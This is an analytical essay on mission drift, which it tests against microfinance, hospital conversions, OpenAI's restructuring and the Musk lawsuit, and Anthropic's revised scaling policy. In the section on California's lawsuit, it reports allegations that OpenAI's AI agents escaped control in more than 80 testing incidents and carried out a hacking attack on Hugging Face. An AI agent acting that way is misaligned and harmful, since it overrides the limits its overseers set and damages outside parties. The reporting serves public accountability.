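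Management researchers sometimes define mission drift by appearances instead. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, defines it as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. This definition works for studying reputations, but it makes drift depend partly on publicity. One of the paper's examples is Facebook, which responded to public criticism with a new mission statement and a large advertising campaign. Such a campaign can close the perceived gap without changing what the company pursues.

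### What drift is not

An organisation can adopt new means to the same end without drifting from its mission. A charity that lends Braille books to blind people, for example, can switch to audiobooks. OpenAI defends its commercial turn in this way, but its mission is so broad that almost anything profitable can count as a means to benefiting humanity, which makes the defence hard to test. A useful check is whether the organisation would give up the new means if they stopped serving the end.

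An organisation can also revise its end openly. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis was an American charity founded in 1938 to fight polio. In 1958, with a vaccine in wide use, it announced that it would work on birth defects as well. Its purpose changed, but donors could see this and stop giving. An open revision can still break a promise to earlier donors, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the organisation's current purpose.

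Finally, the founders may never have meant what they said, as Karen Hao believes was true of OpenAI's founders. The charge should then be deception, and a critic needs evidence of what the founders intended when they made their statements. Their later conduct alone isn't enough, because sincere founders who gave in to pressure might have behaved the same way.

### How survival becomes the purpose

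Mission drift can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the mission. Sociologists call the usual process goal displacement, in which people build an organisation as a means to some end and keeping it going gradually becomes the end.

Robert Michels described this in *Political Parties* (1911), using the German Social Democrats as his main example. The party existed to transform society, and it needed offices, newspapers, funds and paid officials to do so. The officials then had something to lose, and they grew cautious because a bold policy might provoke the government into crushing the party. They could sincerely say that they were protecting the workers' only weapon.

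In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that officials trained to follow rules come to value the rules for their own sake, even when following them defeats their purpose. A safety team could drift in the same way if it came to care more about completing its checklist than about whether the model was safe.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) concerns the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor region. To survive local opposition, the agency gave established farming interests a share in running its agricultural programme. It got their support, but they then shaped its policies to suit themselves. Selznick's case is probably the closest of the three to an AI company that takes money from investors and cloud providers. Grimes and colleagues similarly conclude from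 later research that when an organisation depends on outsiders, its members may shift their attention to whoever controls most of its resources. They also cite a study of a church in which small, uncoordinated decisions built on each other until the church had departed radically from its past.

An organisation that closes can't pursue its mission, so some concern for survival is reasonable. The scaling argument makes it unusually hard to tell when that concern has gone too far. If a careful company can do good only by staying at the frontier (premises 2 and 3), then every decision that brings in money also appears to serve the mission. An employee could therefore mistake goal displacement for good strategy.

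### A four-part test

Four questions help to separate drift from its lookalikes:

1. What did the organisation promise, and to whom?
2. What changed?
3. Who decided, and how openly?
4. What does the organisation do when mission and money conflict?

Specific commitments are much more useful than general aims in testing for mission drift, because it is easier to tell whether a company has broken them. Anyone can check whether a company removed a cap on profits, for example, but it is hard to tell whether it has failed to "benefit humanity". It also matters whether the company made the commitment in a legal charter, a published policy or a conversation with an investor.

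Answering the second question requires comparing what the organisation did before and after, because its slogan or legal form can change without its priorities changing, and vice versa. Grimes (2019) points out that big banks published mission statements about integrity and still took the risks that contributed to the financial crisis.

The third question matters because people who expect to profit from a change shouldn't be the only ones to approve it. Secrecy is also a bad sign, but a weak one, because companies keep many innocent decisions secret.

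The fourth question is the most informative. A company devoted to safety and a company devoted to sales will both release a safe product that sells well, so we can tell them apart only when safety and sales conflict. One sacrifice isn't enough evidence, because a company may give up a little money for good publicity. A company's own list, like the nine costly decisions that Amodei cited in October, will also tend to leave out the conflicts in which it put money first. An outsider would want to know about all the serious conflicts over some period, including the ones nobody publicised.

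### Why a wise change can still wrong someone

Some drift is good. Grimes calls the assumption that new directions damage an organisation "lazy and often false", and Grimes and colleagues argue that drift can help an organisation respond to a changing world. But even if a change works out well, the organisation may not have been free to make it.

Suppose a donor gives $10,000 to a charity hospital that promises free treatment to people without insurance. Ten years later the hospital becomes a company, raises capital and treats many more patients, but charges all of them. This may well be an improvement, but the donor still has a complaint, because the hospital took the money on the understanding that it would treat uninsured people for free.

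The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains such complaints in terms of what promises do for the people who receive them. If I deliberately lead you to expect me to do something, knowing that you want to be able to count on it, I have to do it unless you release me or I have a special justification. Charity law is similar. If a charitable purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can move the money to a related purpose, but trustees generally can't redirect it just because they have thought of something better.

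Three groups may have relied on an AI company's mission:

- Donors gave money and got no shares in return. They have the clearest complaint, and the simplest remedy is to keep the value of their gifts working for the original purpose.
- Recruits may have turned down better-paid jobs. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, write that OpenAI's nonprofit focus allowed it to hire several top researchers, including its co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Some recruits have since become rich from their shares, which compensates them for lost salary but not for years of work on something they wouldn't have chosen.
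- The public gave nothing in exchange, so its complaint looks least like a broken contract. It may still have the most to lose, if governments put off regulating a company because they believed that it would restrain itself.

A company accused of mission drift can reply that its real promise was to do what is best for humanity, and that sticking to an outdated plan would break that promise. This reply is fair for a broad mission but fails for specific commitments, which are meant to bind the company even after it changes its mind. If a company keeps a commitment only while it would have acted that way anyway, the commitment is just a forecast of its behaviour.

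People have less right to rely on a policy whose text allows the company to revise it, unless the company advertised the policy as firm. Even a company with good reason to break a commitment owes early warning and, where possible, a chance to withdraw to the people who relied on it.

### Microfinance and the Compartamos share sale

Microfinance institutions make very small loans to poor people. Compartamos began in Mexico in 1990 as a nonprofit lending mainly to poor rural women. It received $4.3 million in grants and cheap loans, according to CGAP (2007), a development group that was one of its donors. By 2000 it had 60,000 borrowers, and it set up a for-profit finance company that year to raise commercial money and grow faster. The nonprofit paid for part of its stake in that company with $800,000 of American aid.

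On April 20, 2007, the owners of Compartamos sold 30 percent of the bank to the public. Investors wanted 13 times as many shares as were on offer, and CGAP reports that the price rose 22 percent on the first day. *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance* (Salmon, 2007) reports that the bank was earning a return on equity above 50 percent and charging borrowers more than 100 percent a year in interest. The Star Tribune gives an interest rate of at least 79 percent. Muhammad Yunus, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize the year before for his work on microfinance, was among the critics who compared the bank to a loan shark. Compartamos replied in an open letter that making a profit was the best way to fight poverty.

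Compartamos does better on the four-part test than its reputation suggests. It had promised donors that it would lend to the poor, and it still did, with 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006. It changed its legal form openly. According to *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* (2007), the World Bank's investment arm, the original nonprofit and an American nonprofit's investment fund together held about 68 percent of the bank at the time of the sale. But directors and managers held another 23.7 percent, so some of the people running the bank gained personally from high interest rates. The bank could have charged less and grown more slowly, so it may fail the fourth part of the test. Salmon reads CGAP's report as concluding that the profits did come at the borrowers' expense.

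One bank can't show how commercialization affects microfinance in general. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, studied 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. They measured drift mainly by average loan size, because richer customers borrow more. The average didn't rise, although income per person in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Lending to groups and in rural areas increased, and both are signs of serving the poor. But lenders showed less preference for women, which is a sign of drift.

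But more profit per borrower did go with larger loans, and so, even more strongly, did higher costs per borrower. The model behind the study explains why. Leaving out savings deposits and risk, it says:

average loan = (cost per borrower + profit per borrower) ÷ interest margin

The margin is the interest rate the lender charges minus the rate it pays for the money it lends. Suppose a lender spends $60 on each borrower, wants a profit of $20 per borrower and has a margin of 20 percent. Its average loan must then be $400. If it decides to earn $40 per borrower, the average must rise to $500, which excludes the poorest customers. If it also cuts its costs to $40 per borrower, the average can return to $400. Seeking more profit therefore needn't exclude the poor, as long as it also makes the lender more efficient.

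The same formula shows a weakness in the measure. At a margin of 80 percent, the first lender could make its $20 profit on a loan of only $100. Someone judging by loan size would conclude that it was reaching poorer people than before, and would miss the high margin, which is what Yunus objected to. Mersland and Strøm also didn't single out lenders that had switched from nonprofit to for-profit, and left that for later research.

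### Hospitals under new owners

American hospitals allow a more direct test, because hundreds of them have become for-profit while similar hospitals have not. A 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA, by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha, examined 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010. It compared each hospital's record in the two years before conversion with the two years after, and checked the change against 631 similar hospitals. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percent at the hospitals that converted and 0.4 percent at the others, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*. Death rates, quality of care and the share of poor and minority patients did not change meaningfully. In the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called the question of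 profit status "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

That goes too far. The study used data on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65, and had no reliable measure of charity care, as The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* points out. Free care for the uninsured is what one would expect a hospital to cut if its charitable mission weakened. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, used changes in state laws on conversions to isolate the effect of a for-profit orientation. They found that it reduced spending on emergency rooms and on patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Nonprofit hospitals near those that converted had more emergency visits, so some unprofitable patients had probably gone there.

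Older conversions seem to have done more harm. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, found that when hospitals became for-profit between 1984 and 1995, deaths among elderly patients rose in the first two years. Hospitals that gave up for-profit status showed no similar decline in quality. They argue that an owner seeking profit cuts the parts of quality that patients can't easily see, such as planning for care after discharge, and spends on visible things like nice rooms. Joynt's team noted that public reporting of hospital quality began only after those conversions, which may be why the later ones did less harm.

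Private-equity firms are more aggressive owners. They typically buy a hospital partly with debt that the hospital must repay, and aim to sell it within three to seven years. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, compared about 660,000 Medicare stays at 51 hospitals that such firms bought with 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals. Complications that occurred in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4 percent relative to the comparison group, or 4.6 more per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) rose by 38 percent even though the hospitals inserted 16 percent fewer lines.

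Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the hospitals were admitting healthier patients and transferring more of the sick ones. Private-equity firms also choose which hospitals they buy, so the study can't prove that the purchases caused the complications.

A follow-up by Kannan and others found seven more deaths per 10,000 emergency department visits after private equity firms bought hospitals, a rise of 13 percent. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that the hospitals had cut emergency salaries by 18 percent, which the researchers consider the likely cause of the additional deaths. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no significant difference in deaths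 in intensive care, where the hospitals made similar cuts.

Commercial ownership therefore harms the mission in some cases but not others. It seems to do the most harm when the owner wants a quick return, when the people the mission serves can't pay, and when outsiders can't see the quality of the work.

### How far this applies to AI companies

The comparison is weak partly because researchers can study hundreds of lenders and hospitals, but there are only a few frontier labs and no similar group that stayed nonprofit to compare them with. Hospitals also record deaths and infections every day, while an AI company could neglect safety for years without visible harm and then cause a disaster. Its good record so far is therefore much less reassuring than a hospital's.

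Market success is also poor evidence that an AI company has kept to its mission. A company that grows tenfold may have made the world safer or sped up a dangerous race, depending on whether premises 2 and 3 hold. A microfinance lender that reaches ten times as many poor people, by contrast, has plainly done more of what it set out to do, whatever one thinks of its prices.

Hospital patients can sometimes go elsewhere if they learn that a hospital is unsafe. Many of the people whom advanced AI puts at risk aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. The nearest equivalent to public hospital ratings is testing by outside evaluators, who still mostly see only what the companies choose to show them.

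## OpenAI's path from charity to commercial company

OpenAI is the easiest frontier lab to test for mission drift because it made many written promises before it had a product to sell. The four-part test covers what OpenAI promised, what changed, who decided, and what it does when its mission conflicts with making money.

### What OpenAI promised

In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI said that as a nonprofit it aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI remained a nonprofit, published its research and shared its patents, but hardly anything else.

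The Charter followed in 2018 and is more specific. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests before one's own. It promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve safe and beneficial AGI. This helps explain its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

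OpenAI also used the Charter to prepare people for change. It said that it expected to need substantial resources and had to be at the cutting edge. It also warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, so it had given notice before it stopped sharing its research.

### Capped profit and Microsoft

When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, it adopted rules to protect its original mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost money as a result. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

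OpenAI added that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", which left it room to redesign the structure later. It also said it was working exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to figure out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI.

That hope lasted about a year. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and in 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 while keeping its inner workings secret (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). Microsoft's investment eventually passed $13 billion, including a $10 billion deal in 2023. OpenAI had not promised to avoid products, so selling them broke no commitment, but customers and a large backer gave it new reasons to hurry.

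One protection survived these deals. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the charity to govern. The charity could therefore have decided not to sell AGI.

### The board's failed attempt to remove Altman

In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees objected. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests overrode the mechanism for keeping OpenAI to its mission.

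This shows who had power, but it shows their motives less clearly. The directors complained that Altman had not been candid, not that he had made a particular decision to put profit before safety, and employees can support a leader for many reasons. Still, OpenAI had given its employees a financial stake in the company, and it relied on Microsoft for capital. A charity that can't dismiss its chief executive without risking the loss of its staff and main backer doesn't have much control over its business, whatever its legal powers. The Tennessee Valley Authority, as Philip Selznick described it, had a similar problem with the farming interests it depended on.

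### Whether OpenAI dropped the word "safely"

American charities describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024:

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | Wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", share its plans openly, and be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
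| 2018 | Drops the promise to share its plans and capabilities |
| 2021 | Will develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that it will build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Deletes almost everything, leaving only the aim "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Reports that OpenAI deleted "safely" are correct, although the word had been there only since the 2022 return. Every return before that mentioned "safe" AI, so the 2024 return was the first without any reference to safety.

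The deletion is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because the remaining sentence is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter. OpenAI shortened its description without adopting a new purpose, but the shorter version is much harder to violate. In the mission statements quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), Google DeepMind and Anthropic both at least promise to develop AI "responsibly".

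OpenAI's removal of the line about financial return matters more. That line was the only part of the statement an accountant could have checked, and it had already been untrue for years.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to "run and control" its business. The charity would hire staff to work on health care, education and science, and would no longer oversee the company.

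Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, both had a say in its recapitalization. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in charge only after "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta.

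Former OpenAI employees and legal scholars had also campaigned against the plan. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they pointed out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to benefiting humanity and not to "the private gain of any person". They argued that giving up control would violate the charity's duty to its beneficiaries and exceed its legal powers. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on October 28, 2025. The campaigners' comparison shows how much the charity kept:

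| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity's control | Manages the business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Charity governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
| Charity's financial share | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Perhaps 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a warrant for more shares |

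Under the signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year and give California 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control.

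The agreement has weak points too. A two-thirds majority of shareholders can also dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The charity's control depends on a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. Nearly all the charity's directors also sit on the board of the business, so almost the same people would be on both sides of that decision.

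#### What the charity gave up

The restructuring leaves the charity with more money if OpenAI does fairly well and less if it does extremely well. Suppose the old caps would have limited total payouts to investors and employees to $1 trillion, since OpenAI has not published the real figure. If the company eventually produced $500 billion for its owners, the charity would have received almost nothing under the old rules, but its 26 percent stake would now give it $130 billion. If the company produced $10 trillion, the charity would have received about $9 trillion under the old rules and would now get $2.6 trillion.

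If *V* is the total and *C* is the most that everyone else could have taken under the old arrangement, the charity would have received *V* − *C*. It now gets 0.26*V*, which is less than before whenever *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*.

This leaves out the warrant, which entitles the charity to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Outsiders can't tell how much of the loss the warrant makes up, because OpenAI has not disclosed the number of shares. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the charity a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better.

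OpenAI introduced the caps for the case in which AGI made it enormously rich, so the charity lost most from their removal in that case. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the deal to a mugging in which the victim talks the mugger down to taking half the money. The comparison is too harsh for the likely outcomes, in which the charity may well come out ahead, but about right for the extreme ones.

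#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answers that the mission needs far more capital than donors will give, and that the foundation still controls the business. In March 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, the amount OpenAI's founders and their backers pledged in 2015. By September its stake in the business was worth close to $200 billion.

The need for capital is a decent reason to remove the caps on returns, if investors would not have put in enough money with the caps in place. It's a poor reason for the original plan to end the charity's control, which doesn't seem to have been necessary. The charity kept part of its control, and OpenAI could still approach the stock market. In June 2026 it filed preliminary papers for a listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

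### Whether the foundation really controls the business

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence has appeared since. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had pushed back. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this as encouraging, but OpenAI hasn't said when the committee intervened or why.

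The campaigners found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to oversee the business, so the work falls to part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". That description is odd because the foundation is supposed to be able to stop the company from releasing a model.

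Recent board appointments have brought in people from both banking and AI safety. In July 2026 the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both OpenAI's foundation and its business ahead of a possible listing in 2027, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Both banks are OpenAI customers. In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined only the foundation's board. He is one of two directors, out of 11, who don't also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year.

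Christiano also joined the safety committee. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, Christiano wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If the foundation had only wanted to look independent, it would probably have chosen someone less blunt. But the other nine directors can outvote him and Kolter.

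The charity's safety powers also depend on the committee having good rules to apply. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. It is narrower than the older Preparedness Framework and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer policy, so the stricter promises in the older one are easier to abandon.

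#### The promise to stop competing

The Charter's promise to help a safety-minded rival is still on OpenAI's website. The agreement with California requires the business to publish the Charter, and the Delaware conditions require it to use the Charter's principles. But in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI without mentioning the promise to help a rival or the duty to humanity. He also promised to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's principles, but did not explain these omissions.

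The promise may soon matter. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If AGI is that close, a rival a few months behind could easily have a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. OpenAI could still argue that the rival would not build AGI first or isn't "value-aligned". Since OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, it can avoid keeping the promise without openly breaking it.

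### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, which means using money for something other than the charitable purpose it was given for. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

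The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

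Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and the two sides disagreed about when the alleged breach took place. OpenAI argued that he knew enough to sue by 2019, when it set up the for-profit company. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft made a $10 billion investment that he said removed the profit caps.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict showed that Musk's stories were "not facts", but the jury found only that Musk had filed his claims too late. Musk's side can't claim a moral victory either, because the court didn't settle whether there was a charitable trust to breach. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that there wasn't, because Musk had donated without conditions.

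Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Murray and Andhov expect an appeal court to consider only the timing, so even a successful appeal might leave open whether OpenAI drifted from its mission.

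#### What the trial revealed about the founders

By 2017, two years after OpenAI was announced, its founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control of it, and the others refused. Altman and Brockman testified at trial that he then stopped funding OpenAI and tried to merge it into Tesla, his car company. In Musk's account, he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of it.

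So on either account, Musk was willing to take part in a commercial OpenAI on the right terms. That makes him a poor witness for the claim that making money was itself a betrayal, but his willingness has no bearing on whether OpenAI wronged the public or its other donors.

Musk's lawyers also obtained a journal that Brockman kept at the time, in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The entry shows that Brockman saw a moral problem, but that problem was at least partly unfairness to a co-founder. The plans from 2017 also don't prove Karen Hao's suspicion that the founders were insincere in 2015, since the founders may have learned only later what computing power costs.

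### The dismissed researchers and California's lawsuit

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

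Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a real confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Without the investigation's findings, the dismissals are weak evidence about OpenAI's mission. They could still make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators, as the three researchers say they fear. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This suggests OpenAI had not turned against outside scrutiny in general, though it may want more control over how that scrutiny happens.

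On the day of that announcement, November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business over the attack on Hugging Face. He had agreed to the restructuring a year earlier partly because OpenAI promised to put safety first. In the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), he blames a culture that prized "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

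OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to California's complaint. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, surrender any profits from them, and each pay $2,500 for every proven violation.

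No court has ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI says it has been tightening its test environments and adding monitoring. But on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required", which supports Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on the restructuring agreement. If California wins, that will show that OpenAI was careless or misleading, but not necessarily that the foundation failed in its duty to the mission. Naming the foundation as a defendant does make that question harder to avoid.

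### Which changes count as drift

The commercial company OpenAI created in 2019 was a new means to the same end. OpenAI announced the change, limited what investors could earn, and let only directors without a financial stake vote on conflicts between investors' interests and the mission. Its retreat from open research is similar, because OpenAI had given notice of it in the Charter, although it's suspicious that secrecy also helped sales.

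Removing the profit caps and the charity's right to govern AGI counts as mission drift. Both were specific commitments about what would happen if OpenAI succeeded, and both limited private gain, which OpenAI's legal purpose excludes. OpenAI made these changes in public and under the scrutiny of the attorneys general, which counts in its favour on the third part of the test. But openness doesn't restore what the public lost, and humanity, the intended beneficiary, can't withdraw its support as a donor could.

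The best evidence on the fourth part is the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024 and then dropped. The company would have ended the charity's oversight altogether if public officials hadn't intervened, so the charity's remaining powers don't show that OpenAI's leaders still put the mission first.

OpenAI's safety record is mixed. The company paused some of its most important work twice in 2026, and its committee has delayed models, so it doesn't always put revenue first. It also let tests continue after warnings that its agents were misbehaving, which could reflect commercial pressure or ordinary incompetence. A full list of the committee's interventions, including times when the company overruled its safety staff, would help distinguish between the two. OpenAI could publish one in its annual mission report.

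## Anthropic's safety pledges and its commercial growth

The clearest commitments that OpenAI dropped were about money. Anthropic made no such commitments, so the case that it has drifted rests mainly on two promises about speed. Critics say Anthropic promised not to push the frontier of AI capability, and to stop if its models outgrew its safeguards. Only the second promise became official policy.

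### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

There is little written evidence that Anthropic promised to stay behind the leading AI developer, and its 2023 strategy statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, does not make that promise. In it, Anthropic wrote that it must "make every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and begun releasing it once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. But it also warned that "excessive caution" would leave careful researchers stuck with models far behind the frontier.

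The stronger version comes from people's memories of conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls discussing the subject with Amodei in October 2022 and concluding that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit that description, but Claude 3 Opus did not. Some employees have since said that staying behind was a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment.

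Two people with the same impression are less likely to have misheard Amodei, but he may have described a plan that both took for a pledge. On Scanlon's account of promises, Amodei's exact words matter less than what he knew. If he knew that an investor was counting on the plan and let him continue, Amodei owed him at least a warning before Anthropic changed course. There is good evidence that Anthropic's practice changed and that some supporters were surprised, but it is too weak to show that Anthropic broke a promise.

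One commitment in the 2023 statement was more specific. Anthropic said it would act as if AI might be very hard to make safe until it had enough evidence otherwise, and would "sound the alarm" if safety methods looked likely to fail. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. Fourteen months later he asked the whole industry to slow down, which comes close to sounding the alarm. Critics complain that Anthropic never specified what evidence would lead it to sound the alarm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the call came promptly or late.

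### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is better evidence, because anyone can compare the versions. On pausing, the first version and the one that took effect on February 24, 2026 differ as follows:

| | September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When Anthropic has to stop | When it can't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reach the next level of capability | No fixed point; Anthropic explains in published reports whether the benefits justify the risks |
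| Whether rivals' behaviour matters | No, although Anthropic kept the right to revise the policy | Anthropic follows its own plans regardless, but commits to the stricter industry-wide standard only if it is confident that relevant rivals meet it too |
| Safeguards for the most capable models | Largely undefined, for Anthropic to fill in later | A developer "should make a strong argument" that the model is safe |
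| Checks | Internal procedures, including a Responsible Scaling Officer | A risk report every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases |

Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", according to Firstpost, and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it dropped the commitment before ever having to act on it.

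Anthropic gave three more specific reasons in its review of the old policy. First, it had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but the tests proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Slower laboratory trials didn't resolve the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, some safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

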